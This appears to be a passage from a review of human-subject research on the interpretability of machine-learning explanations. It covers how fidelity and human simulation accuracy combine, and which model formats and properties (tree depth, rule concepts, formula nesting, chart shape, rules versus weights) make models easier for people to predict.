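Researchers can score people's answers to questions about a surrogate against either the surrogate's outputs or the black box's outputs. The first method tests whether people can use the surrogate, and the second tests whether they can predict the model that makes the decisions.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) and *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) both treat simulation as a single test of whether an explanation is faithful and whether people can understand it. For a surrogate, this works only if people's predictions are scored against the black box's outputs. If they were scored against the surrogate's outputs, someone who understood the surrogate perfectly would get full marks even if the surrogate were very inaccurate.

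The two kinds of agreement are related through fidelity. Let *s* be the probability that a person gives the same answer as the surrogate, and *f* the surrogate's fidelity. With two possible outputs, the person can match the black box in two ways:

1. The person follows the surrogate correctly and the surrogate is right about the black box. If the two kinds of error are independent, this has probability *sf*.
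2. The person misreads the surrogate on a case where the surrogate is wrong about the black box. With only two outputs, the two errors cancel out. This has probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*).

The total is

P(person matches black box) = *sf* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)

Suppose surrogate A has a fidelity of 0.95, and people reproduce its answers 70% of the time. Surrogate B has a fidelity of 0.85, and people reproduce its answers 95% of the time.

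| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, *f* | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person matches surrogate, *s* | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Person matches black box, if errors are independent | 0.68 | 0.815 |
| Lowest possible value | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Highest possible value | 0.75 | 0.90 |

People would predict the black box much better with surrogate B, even though A has higher fidelity. Even perfect fidelity would only raise A's result to 0.70, because people read A correctly 70% of the time. If the black box rejected 70% of applicants, someone with no surrogate could do better than a reader of A by always answering "reject".

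The formula can also be written as

P(person matches black box) = ½ + 2(*s* − ½)(*f* − ½)

Improving a surrogate's fidelity or its readability helps more when the other is high. For surrogate A, raising *s* by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the result, while raising *f* by one point adds only 0.4. Simplifying A would therefore be worthwhile even if each point gained in *s* lowered *f* by two points, at least for small changes.

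The independence assumption can easily fail. The lender's scorecard has a fidelity of 15/16 because it wrongly rejects applicants with high income and low debt but no guarantor or savings. Suppose a reader makes only one mistake with the scorecard, on this same combination, because rejecting such an applicant seems absurd. This reader's *s* is also 15/16, so the formula gives a match with the black box of about 0.88, but the reader matches it on all 16 combinations. If the mistake were on any other combination, the match would be 14/16, or about 0.88.

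Errors may also coincide on borderline cases. A surrogate is often least faithful near the boundary between approval and rejection, where a person's small mistake in adding up points is also most likely to change the decision. When errors coincide, people match the black box more often than the formula predicts, but they match it less often than predicted if they err mostly where the surrogate is right.

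The last two rows of the table show the limits of the result, which must lie between *s* + *f* − 1 and 1 − |*s* − *f*| however the errors are related (if *s* and *f* add up to at least 1). The ranges for A and B don't overlap, so B is better in this example even if the errors aren't independent. The ranges will usually overlap for surrogates that are closer together, and researchers would then have to mark people's answers against the black box directly.

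The formula has two other conditions. The model must have only two possible outputs, because with more, two errors may not cancel out and the second term is too large. Both *s* and *f* must also refer to the same mix of cases. If researchers measure fidelity on real applicants but test people on a balanced set, they can't put the two numbers directly into the formula.

### How people do with less accurate explanations

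In an experiment, Baer and colleagues controlled how correct the explanations were. They recruited 200 people online and showed each a series of wavy lines. An AI had supposedly sorted the lines into two classes, and the participants had to predict the class of each line.

Baer and colleagues generated each line as a random walk, then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The peak or valley covered 15% of the line's length, at a random position. Random walks have their own peaks and valleys, so it was hard to tell which one determined the class. The study used no actual AI, and the explanation was a coloured highlight showing which part of the line the AI had supposedly used, but not which class it had predicted.

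Baer and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. In the 100% group, the highlight was centred on the right part of the line. In the other groups, they shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that part. Each person had 20 practice trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it, then described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

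| Correctness of explanation | Participants | Average simulation accuracy | Could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data were compatible with no loss or with a loss of up to 15 percentage points. Accuracy did not drop meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%. But accuracy at 70% was already close to guessing, so a steady decline that levelled off near guessing would look much the same.

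In the 100% group, some people did very well and others hardly beat chance, a split that the averages don't show. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who did well, and nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 0.75. So even with perfectly correct explanations, many participants couldn't predict the AI, even though the task's rule fit in one sentence.

Accurate prediction and correct explanation also did not always go together. In the 100% group, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, but only 12 of them could state the rule. Nine described a wrong rule, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlight without being able to describe it. In the 85% group, 17 people stated the rule, but only 8 of them got at least 16 trials right, perhaps because shifted highlights made the rule harder to apply.

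People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their performance. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% still agreed in the 55% group, where the average participant performed barely better than chance. Ratings were related to accuracy only in the 100% group, and mainly among people who predicted well.

These percentages most resemble internal fidelity, since they describe whether the explanation points to what the AI used. They don't measure whether outputs match, because a highlight has no output to compare with the AI's. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the worst explanations misled people or merely failed to help.

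### Deeper trees, slower answers and more trust

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) used actual surrogates in an experiment at Cardiff University with Airbus, reported in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*. They told 57 psychology students that an AI could use seven measurements, such as alcohol and colour intensity, to identify the region a wine came from almost perfectly. The students had to learn to do the same. Some worked with a surrogate tree of depth 1, 2 or 3, and a control group had no tree.

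All the students categorised 60 wines with feedback and then 60 without it. Those with a tree could look at it in both phases, and then did a third phase without the tree or feedback.

Students with a tree were clearly more accurate than the control group. The tree's depth had very little effect on accuracy, but decisions took about three times as long at depth 3 as at depth 1. The students' accuracy fell significantly once they no longer had the tree, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that the students kept some of what they had learned from it.

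Students with deeper trees said they understood the AI better and trusted it more, the opposite of what a size measure would suggest, but they were slower and no more accurate. Students trusted the AI less with a tree of depth 1 or 2 than with no tree at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an explanation can be too simple to inspire trust, and that students who had worked hard on a deep tree may have persuaded themselves to trust it.

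Another, less psychological explanation is that deeper trees may have been more faithful and the students noticed. Zhang and colleagues treat depth as a stand-in for fidelity, but they don't report how often each tree agreed with the AI, so we can't apply the formula for *s* and *f*. Because the AI was supposedly almost perfect, the experiment also can't separate predicting the AI from being right about the wine. A tree of depth 3 is still small, so the results don't show what happens when trees become too large to read comfortably.

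### Scoring a model by what people can anticipate

Researchers often call a model interpretable because it belongs to a certain class, such as trees or linear models. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) instead measured how well people could answer questions about each model. They ran one study with 168 people who worked in education and another with 168 who worked in real estate. The education group saw models that predicted which students would fail, and the real estate group saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

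Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model. The black box was a random forest with or without SHAP, a method that shows how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. The interpretable model was a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. For each model, participants also learned which features were most important overall. They then predicted the model's output for one student or house, named its most important feature, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

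Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models, as groups, on either task. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. In the education study, participants who saw the black box without SHAP predicted outputs best, though they had the least information about the model. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra detail of a diagram or formula overloaded some participants.

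This is good evidence against assuming that a model is easy to use because of its class, but weaker evidence that black boxes are equally understandable. Participants did each task only once per model, using one of four profiles. They also worked in the relevant field, so a teacher could have matched the model's prediction by judging which student would fail, without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal balanced their test cases to prevent this.

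The results for naming the most important feature have a different weakness. Participants saw a particular student or house but had to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that this confused some participants.

Even so, one mistake was specific to trees. Participants often named the feature at the top of the diagram, or one near the bottom, as the most important, although they had information about feature importance that showed otherwise. Readers of the lender's tree could make the same mistake, because income is at the top even though all four features had main effects of the same size in the earlier calculation. One could redraw the tree with the guarantor at the top without changing any decision.

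## Which properties of a model make it hard for people to use?

A tree with more leaves usually has longer paths and more features, and takes up more of the page. To find out which of these properties makes a model harder to use, researchers have kept the format fixed and varied one property at a time.

### How far down the tree the answer is

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied this question using decision trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and reptiles. They chose animals because all participants would know the subject. Their online survey had 98 questions and 69 respondents, who were data-mining experts, students and other IT specialists. Fifty-two respondents answered every question, and 17 did only the first task.

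The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7. They also differed in branching factor, the number of branches that leave each test, which ranged from 2 to 4. Four of the six tasks had right answers:

| Task | What respondents did | Questions | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Found the class of an animal from a list of its attributes | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Said which attributes would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to fall into another class | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
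| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Found the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that can't fly | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The first task is forward simulation and the second is a form of counterfactual simulation. In the other two tasks, respondents rated 11 trees for comprehensibility and compared 8 pairs of trees.

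The property that mattered most was what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer a given question. They say earlier work had overlooked it. For a question about a single case, it is much like the local complexity described earlier. In the lender's tree, question depth is 2 for an applicant with high income and low debt, but 4 for one with high income, high debt, a guarantor and savings.

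To isolate the effect of depth, they compared questions of different depths about trees with the same branching factor and number of leaves. In the classify task, respondents took significantly longer to answer the deeper question in 13 of 18 comparisons, and rated it significantly harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question wasn't trivial, because a reader can ignore the rest of the tree if the answer is near the top. The number of leaves mattered more in the validate and discover tasks, where respondents had to look at more of the tree.

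These effects are mainly on time and perceived difficulty. In the three harder tasks, accuracy tended to fall as questions got deeper, but not significantly. In the explain task, respondents had to click once for every level of depth, so deeper questions would have taken longer even if they were no harder to think through. The classify task needed only one click.

A tree's overall depth seemed to matter little once the number of leaves was fixed. Respondents rated their preference between two nine-leaf trees, with depths of 2 and 4, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.15, close to no preference. They were more divided about branching. Some strongly preferred a tree with two-way splits, and about as many strongly preferred a shallower one with three-way splits, which may explain why branching had a limited effect on average.

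Wording and layout made a large difference too. Checking a negated statement took longer and produced more errors than checking a positive one, and negation had a larger effect than question depth, number of leaves or branching. On the comparison scale, respondents preferred a graphical tree to a plain-text version by an average of 2.31 points and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54, compared with 1.92 for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10. Someone who wants a more readable surrogate could therefore start with its wording and layout, since changing them does not reduce fidelity.

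### Scoring a tree by its paths

Piltaver and colleagues proposed two metrics that take the length of each path into account:

c₁ = Σ_l w_l d_l

c₂ = Σ_l w_l Σ_{i ∈ path(root, l)} b_i

Both sum over the leaves *l*, where d_l is the depth of a leaf, b_i is the branching factor at a test on the path to it, and w_l weights the leaf by its importance.

The lender's tree has seven leaves at depths 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2. With every weight set to 1, c₁ is 21. Every test has two branches, so c₂ is twice that, 42. This ratio holds for any tree with only two-way splits and changes only when some tests have more branches.

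The weights make the metrics more informative. If each leaf's weight is the share of applicants who reach it, c₁ becomes the average number of tests per applicant. This average is 2.625 when all 16 combinations are equally likely.

If only one applicant in ten has a guarantor and one in ten has savings, while high income and low debt each still have a 50% chance, the average falls to about 2.3 tests per applicant. Redrawing the tree with the guarantor at the top and savings next raises the average to about 2.6, even though both trees make the same decisions and have seven leaves, a depth of 4 and an unweighted c₁ of 21.

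Neither metric matched respondents' ratings as well as a plain count of leaves did:

| Measure | Correlation with average rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| c₂, weighted by share of cases | 0.94 |
| c₂, unweighted | 0.90 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| c₁, unweighted | 0.74 |
| Depth | 0.57 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 |

This result supports using leaf count to measure how difficult a small tree looks as a whole, but it is a weak test of the new metrics. It covers only 11 trees, and respondents rated entire trees, so question depth couldn't vary. A fairer test would check whether a weighted metric predicts how long people take to answer a realistic mix of questions.

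### New concepts cost more than extra rules

Rule sets have no paths, so their difficulty must come from something else. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested three candidates:

- **Length.** The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's output had 2 or 5 terms.
- **New concepts.** A concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. There were 1, 3 or 5 of them. In some rule sets each concept had a name and a separate definition, and in others the rules spelled out its conditions in full.
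- **Repeated terms.** The conditions that applied to the case in question appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

They ran each test in two settings, one about food and one about medicine. The rules described what would satisfy or cure an alien, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each participant chose a suitable food or drug, checked whether a suggested one was suitable, and judged whether that would change if one fact about the alien were different.

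Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. They estimated these effects on the time people took to give a correct answer:

| Change to the rule set | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 s |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 to 2.4 s |
| One more concept | 5.9 to 6.0 s |
| Naming and defining concepts separately | 7.9 to 13.0 s |
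| One more repetition | 0.9 to 1.9 s |

The ranges cover the two settings. Both effects of concepts were statistically significant in both settings, while the effects of length were significant in only one and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. Increasing the number of concepts from one to five would add about 24 seconds, while increasing the number of lines from two to ten would add only 8 or 9.

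None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the difficulty showed up in response times instead. As with trees, the difficulty of a model depended a lot on what people had to do with it, and this did affect accuracy. Participants generally made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than when they chose a food or drug themselves, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer.

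Naming concepts slowed people down, which surprised the researchers. For example, a lender could define "prime" as high income and low debt, and "backed" as having a guarantor and savings. The policy would then be "approve if prime" and "approve if backed", which has two conditions instead of four if the definitions aren't counted. That policy is smaller by most measures, but the experiment suggests that people would take longer to use it.

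The delay may arise partly because readers have to go back and forth between rules and definitions. The definitions also add lines, but at about a second per line, three extra lines would account for only about 3 of the 8 to 13 seconds. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the delay remains when the concept is familiar or appears many times. For example, a loan officer who has used the word "prime" for years wouldn't need to look it up.

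The results also matter for algorithms that learn rule sets. Lakkaraju and colleagues, for instance, discourage rules from overlapping, which is close to limiting repeated terms. Lage and colleagues think it may be better to focus on length and new concepts. Their evidence for this ranking is fairly narrow, since they hand-wrote only one rule set for each combination of settings. The length experiment therefore used six rule sets, and a quirk in one of them could affect the estimates.

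### Turning people's answers into a score

Experiments like these can also supply the weights for a complexity score, so that a computer can apply the results to models nobody has tested. Virgolin and colleagues did this with their survey on mathematical formulas. They grouped the 2,672 answers by four features of the formula in question and dropped groups with fewer than 10 answers. That left 73 data points, to which they fitted a linear model:

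score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc

- ℓ is the size of the formula, counting its variables, constants and operations.
- n_o is the number of operations.
- n_nao is the number of operations other than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as a cosine or a square root.
- n_naoc is the number of times one of these operations applies directly to the result of another.

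The fitted outcome is the previous section's combined measure of correctness and confidence, expressed as a percentage. It has the same weakness as before, which is that confident mistakes can raise it.

The formula (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) has ten parts: two variables, three constants and five operations, one of which is a cosine. Its score is 79.1 − 2.0 − 2.5 − 3.4 = 71.2. Another formula from the survey, 5√sin(x − 3.14), has only seven parts, but it takes the square root of a sine, so its score is lower, at 79.1 − 1.4 − 2.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 64.4. A measure based only on size would rank the second formula above the first.

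Wrapping a sine in a square root lowers the score by 8.6 points, whereas adding a variable to the end of a sum lowers it by 0.9. So according to this model, one nested function adds as much difficulty for people as nine or ten extra terms.

The model explains only about half of the variation in the data, with an average error of 26%, so a seven-point gap between two formulas is weak evidence that people would find one harder. Virgolin and colleagues also pooled experts with beginners, and combined questions about computing an output with questions about a formula's general behaviour.

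Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in place of size in an algorithm that searches for formulas that are both accurate and simple. On 9 of the datasets, the most accurate formulas found with the new score had significantly lower error on new data than the most accurate ones found by minimising size. These formulas were often longer but had fewer nested functions. The researchers judged them at least as interpretable as the ones found by minimising size, but did not test people on them.

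*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) scores charts by the number of visual chunks they contain. The charts show generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, so readers see a grid of line graphs. A curve has one more chunk than it has turning points, because people tend to see a line as continuous until it changes direction. If a feature's effect is a straight line, the chart can show it either as its own graph or as a bar whose length gives the slope.

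To see how long each element takes to read, they asked 305 people to study and memorise one of 27 sets of charts about house prices. With *V* for the number of chunks in curves, *L* for straight-line graphs and *B* for bars, their result was

log(reading time) = 0.039*V* + 0.071*L* + 0.048*B* + other terms

Each chunk of a curve adds about 4% to the reading time, each straight-line graph about 7% and each bar about 5%. A curve with two turning points has three chunks, so it adds about 12%. The other terms in the reading-time estimate include the reader's age and how accurately they remembered the charts.

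The weight for chunks is hard to interpret because the curves in this study had about 3.4 chunks each, with little variation, so the number of chunks mostly reflected the number of curves. When Abdul and colleagues included both numbers in the same model, additional chunks were associated with slightly shorter reading times. The data therefore show that people need more time to read more curves, but they are poor evidence that a wavy curve takes longer to read than a smooth one. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) examines more directly how the number of peaks and dips in a curve relates to the mental effort people report.

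Such a score still helps designers choose between models. Abdul and colleagues generated many hybrid models that keep a few informative curves and turn the other features into bars or drop them. On two of four datasets, some hybrids were about as accurate as a full set of curves, and their calculated reading load was as low as that of a short list of weights.

### When the order and the method look familiar

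A computer can sometimes choose among several equally good solutions. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied such cases using packing problems, in which items of different sizes have to fit into bins so that as much as possible gets packed. They showed 73 people pairs of optimal solutions to the same problem and asked which was easier to understand. They used three measures of what might make a solution hard to follow.

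**Distance from a familiar method.** Many people would start with the largest bin and fill it with the largest items that fit. The measure counts the item placements that must be removed or added to turn a solution into the one this method gives. Suppose there are bins of size 10 and 6, and items of size 6, 5, 4 and 1. The familiar method puts 6 and 4 in the large bin and 5 and 1 in the small one. Putting 5, 4 and 1 in the large bin and 6 in the small one also fills both bins, but three items are in different bins. Moving them back takes three removals and three additions, so this solution scores 6.

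**Complexity of composition.** This measure treats a bin as complex if its contents are surprising under a simple statistical model:

surprise = −[ln p(*N*) + ln p(*C* | *N*) + ln p(*E* | *N*)]

*N* is the number of items in the bin, *C* their relative sizes and *E* the share of the bin that is empty. The model favours bins that hold few items and are either nearly full or nearly empty. A solution's score is the average of its bins' scores.

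The **visual disorder** of a row of numbers is 1 minus the absolute value of its rank correlation with the same numbers in sorted order. Four items shown as 6, 5, 4, 1 are sorted in descending order, so their disorder is 0. In the order 5, 1, 6, 4, three pairs are ascending and three are descending, so the correlation is 0 and the disorder is 1. The overall score averages the disorder of the items and the bins, weighted by the number of each. If there are two sorted bins and the four items are in the second order, the score is (2 × 0 + 4 × 1)/6, or about 0.67.

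All three measures predicted people's choices. When a solution scored one standard deviation higher than its rival, the odds that people chose it as easier to understand fell by 27% for distance from the familiar method, 21% for composition and 31% for visual disorder. But together with a measure of layout, the three explained only about 8% of the variation in choices. Most participants made consistent choices when Pegler and colleagues checked, so other properties that nobody has measured yet probably matter to people too.

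The study measured what people said was easier but didn't test whether they understood the solutions they preferred. The result on visual order is still useful for surrogates, because a designer can sort the columns of a decision table or the rules of a rule set without changing any decisions. Sorting would therefore be worth doing even for a modest benefit.

### Why a longer rule can be more convincing

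People may prefer a model because they find it convincing, even if they have trouble using it. *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines comprehensibility and plausibility separately. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

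Rules that are easy to apply can differ in how plausible people find them. For example, two such rules about which cities have a high quality of life both separated the cities well. One was "Host city of the Olympic Summer Games", and the other used the number of bands and airlines in a city. People rated the first as much more plausible.

A longer rule can be more plausible. Having a trunk is enough to tell elephants from other animals, but a description that also mentions large size, grey skin, tusks and big ears gives a much better picture of an elephant. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that people may find such a description more convincing even when the extra conditions don't change which cases the rule covers.

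To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules, usually a shorter and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths, quality of life in cities and film ratings. Participants knew enough about these subjects to follow the rules but not enough to check them. Across all their experiments, the researchers collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people. The researchers found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects people preferred longer ones.

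Familiarity with a subject may affect what size of model people find easy to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which students rated larger models as more comprehensible when the subject was employment, which they were expected to know well, and smaller models as more comprehensible when it was contact lenses, which they knew less about. Each additional condition is one more thing to keep track of, unless the reader knows the subject well enough to recognise the condition as relevant.

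None of this shows that people understand longer rules better, because an extra condition can make a rule more plausible while making people worse at predicting the black box. The lender's first rule could read "if income is high, debt is low and the applicant has a steady job, approve". If every past applicant with high income and low debt also had a steady job, this rule would fit the records just as well as the shorter one, and might reassure a customer more. But the black box ignores jobs, so a reader asked what would happen if the applicant lost their job would wrongly say "reject".

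Piltaver et al. and Lage et al. measured how quickly and accurately people answered questions, so a preference for longer rules does not refute their findings. A designer might reasonably want rules that people both prefer and can use well, but would need to measure preference and performance separately.

### Predicting a complex algorithm without seeing it

The strongest challenge to "smaller is better" comes from a study that did measure prediction. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that people can predict an algorithm of any complexity if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind, compact if people can think of what it does as a single concept, and aligned if the algorithm and the person apply this concept in the same way.

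They tested this on 25 algorithms for ranking posts in a social media feed, and decided in advance which criteria each one met. Some examples:

| Ranks posts by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing quality, as rated by a language model | yes | yes | yes |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | no | yes | yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | yes | no | yes |
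| Number of likes, with random noise added | yes | yes | no |

Each of the 1,250 participants saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, with no description of how it worked. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three criteria, and 54% for the other 20. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% on each of the five and at most 61.6% on each of the others. People did well with a language model's ratings and badly with a count of commas, although a program for counting commas is far simpler. A program's size is evidently a poor guide to whether people can predict its output.

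Most of those who did well had worked out what the algorithm was doing. When Popowski and colleagues asked participants to describe their algorithm, 61% of those with one of the five predictable algorithms gave a description that matched it well or completely, compared with fewer than 1% for the other algorithms. But some people predicted well despite misunderstanding the algorithm. Posts with many likes also tend to have many retweets and views, so someone who thought an algorithm ranked by retweets when it actually ranked by likes could still be right most of the time. That person would fail on a post with many retweets and few likes, much like a surrogate that uses postcode in place of income.

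The result is less surprising for alignment than for the other two criteria. An algorithm is aligned if its answers agree with those a person would give using the same concept, which comes close to saying that the person can predict it. Adding random noise also makes an algorithm harder to predict, however well someone understands it. Popowski and colleagues classified the algorithms themselves, and only five met all the criteria, so it would be good to test the theory on algorithms that someone else chose and classified.

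Availability also means something different for a written surrogate, because readers can see its conditions and don't have to guess them. Participants had to discover the ranking rule from examples, and few people would think of counting commas. If the rule had been on the screen, they could have counted them.

Compactness carries over more directly, and may help explain why new concepts made models harder to use in the experiment by Lage and colleagues. Their participants had to learn arbitrary combinations of facts about aliens, whereas "writing quality" is a concept people already have. If unfamiliarity is the reason, a surrogate that uses its readers' own concepts could be easier to use than one with fewer but unfamiliar parts. To test this, researchers would need to give people the same rules with familiar and unfamiliar concepts, and check their predictions against the black box's output.

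## Do people understand trees, rules, tables or weights best?

No format has done best in every experiment. Tables did best in one study and trees in another. In a large recent comparison of trees with weights, the better choice depended on the data and on whether people could still see the explanation. The results disagree partly because it is hard to change only the format. A tree and a set of weights usually make slightly different decisions, so people may do better with one of them for reasons unrelated to format.

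### Trees, rules and tables

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) had students compare pairs of models and judge which was easier to understand. The models came from six learning algorithms, three that produce trees and three that produce rules. Overall, the students found the trees more understandable. Piltaver and colleagues, who report that there were 50 students, cite this result as a reason for focusing on trees in their own survey.

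The students judged the models without having to use them, so the result shows which models looked clearer. The trees and rules also differed in more than format, because each algorithm had learned its own model from the data. The students' ratings varied with model size, so a difference in size could explain part of the preference for trees.

*User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Dumas and Frénay, 2019) distinguishes this kind of task from one in which people use a model to classify cases while researchers measure their accuracy, time and confidence. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) used the second kind in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. Their participants were business students who, according to Piltaver and colleagues, had no experience with any of the formats. The students classified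 cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. They were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables.

The tables were the type Mues, Huysmans and colleagues had used for credit scoring, in which no case fits more than one column. The lender's table shows why this format could help. To check the statement "the lender never approves anyone with high debt", a reader can go along the debt row, stop at each "no" and look at the decision below. The second column ends in "approve", so the statement is false. The rule set contains the same exception, but the reader has to notice that the second rule doesn't mention debt.

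Older experiments favoured other formats. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) describes two. In 1986, Vessey and Weber found that structured if-then-else text worked better than trees or tables when people had to identify the conditions that lead to a given action. In 1992, Subramanian and colleagues asked people to simulate investment strategies and found that trees were better than tables for interpreting conditional logic.

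The different tasks may explain some of this. Vessey and Weber's participants had to work backwards from an action to its conditions. Someone who wants to know how to get a loan can read the answer directly from the lender's two rules, but would have to combine columns 1, 2 and 5 of the table. To look up the decision for one applicant, though, they only need to find the right column. This explanation is less convincing for the result on investment strategies, since simulating a strategy is much like classifying a case.

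### Rule sets and rule lists

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared their own rule sets with Bayesian rule lists, which come from a different learning algorithm. According to Yuan and colleagues, people interpreted the rule sets more accurately and efficiently.

A rule list can be harder to read even if it is no longer than the rule set. The lender's decisions also fit in this list:

1. If there is a guarantor and there are savings, approve.
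2. Else, if debt is high, reject.
3. Else, if income is high, approve.
4. Else, reject.

The list makes the same decisions as the rule set, and both have four conditions. But someone who read only the second line would conclude that high debt always leads to rejection, and someone who read only the third would conclude that high income is enough. To interpret either line correctly, the reader has to remember which applicants the earlier lines already covered.

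This difficulty is probably greatest in long lists that alternate between decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues' result fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect, because the two algorithms produced different rules and also connected them differently.

### A tree, a list and a network as decision aids

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) compared a tree and a rule list with a neural network. The models controlled a simulated cart, moving it left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. The tree and the list came from programs that had learned the task by trial and error, so they were not surrogates.

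Fifteen people used the tree, the list and the network. For each model, they worked out what it would do in five situations, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. The researchers had replaced the network's weights with binary values to make the arithmetic easier, but participants still rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. After the questionnaire, participants saw the full network and consistently said they would have given up if asked to use it.

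The results cover ratings and times but not the share of correct answers, so someone who answered quickly but wrongly would count in a format's favour. Silva and colleagues also report no direct comparison between the tree and the list, and one would be hard to interpret because the two models behaved differently. In the simulation, the tree earned an average reward of 499.5, the list 414.4 and the full network 500.

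Bell and colleagues found no such advantage over black boxes, but unlike Silva and colleagues, they didn't ask participants to work through a black box by hand. Silva and colleagues' study therefore compares how easily people can execute each model. That is only one part of understanding a model, and few people would choose to do it with a black box.

### Rules against weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a much larger experiment, partly to test a cognitive model of how people read explanations. They trained one neural network to predict whether a wine was high or low quality and another to predict whether a mushroom was edible, each from six attributes. The wine network classified about 85.0% of new cases correctly, and the mushroom network about 78.2%.

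The researchers then fitted two global surrogates to each network, a decision tree for the rules and a linear model for the weights. Participants saw the linear model as a table with a number to multiply by each attribute. The surrogate predicted one type of wine or mushroom if the total was positive and the other if it was negative. The types were labelled "Type 1" and "Type 2", which made it harder for participants to rely on what they already knew.

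The 340 participants did the study online. One group saw the tree, another saw the weights, and a hybrid group saw one or the other at random. Each person did 40 forward-simulation trials and then 40 counterfactual trials, some with the explanation on screen and some without. The paper reports 27,600 trials in total, slightly more than 80 per person.

Two controls made the comparison fairer. The network gave each of the two answers in half the cases, so guessing would score 50%. Both surrogates agreed with the network on 90% of the cases, so following either one perfectly would score 90%. After each forward trial, participants learned the network's answer.

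These are the shares of forward trials in which people correctly predicted the network:

| | Tree visible | Tree hidden | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | no significant difference from visible |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | no significant difference from hidden | 72.3% |

People predicted both networks much better with the tree on the screen than from memory. Having the weights on the screen made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to recall than to read, and that people can internalise weights more easily.

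For mushrooms, the weights may have added very little. People who could see them scored 65.6%, hardly more than the 63.9% scored by people trying to remember the tree. Everyone received feedback, so participants could have learned that much from examples alone. A group that never saw an explanation would have helped to test this, but the experiment didn't include one.

The wine results are better evidence that people remember weights. With no explanation on the screen, people who had seen the weights scored 72.3%, compared with 63.9% for people who had seen the tree. Both groups had the same kind of feedback.

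### What people did with each format

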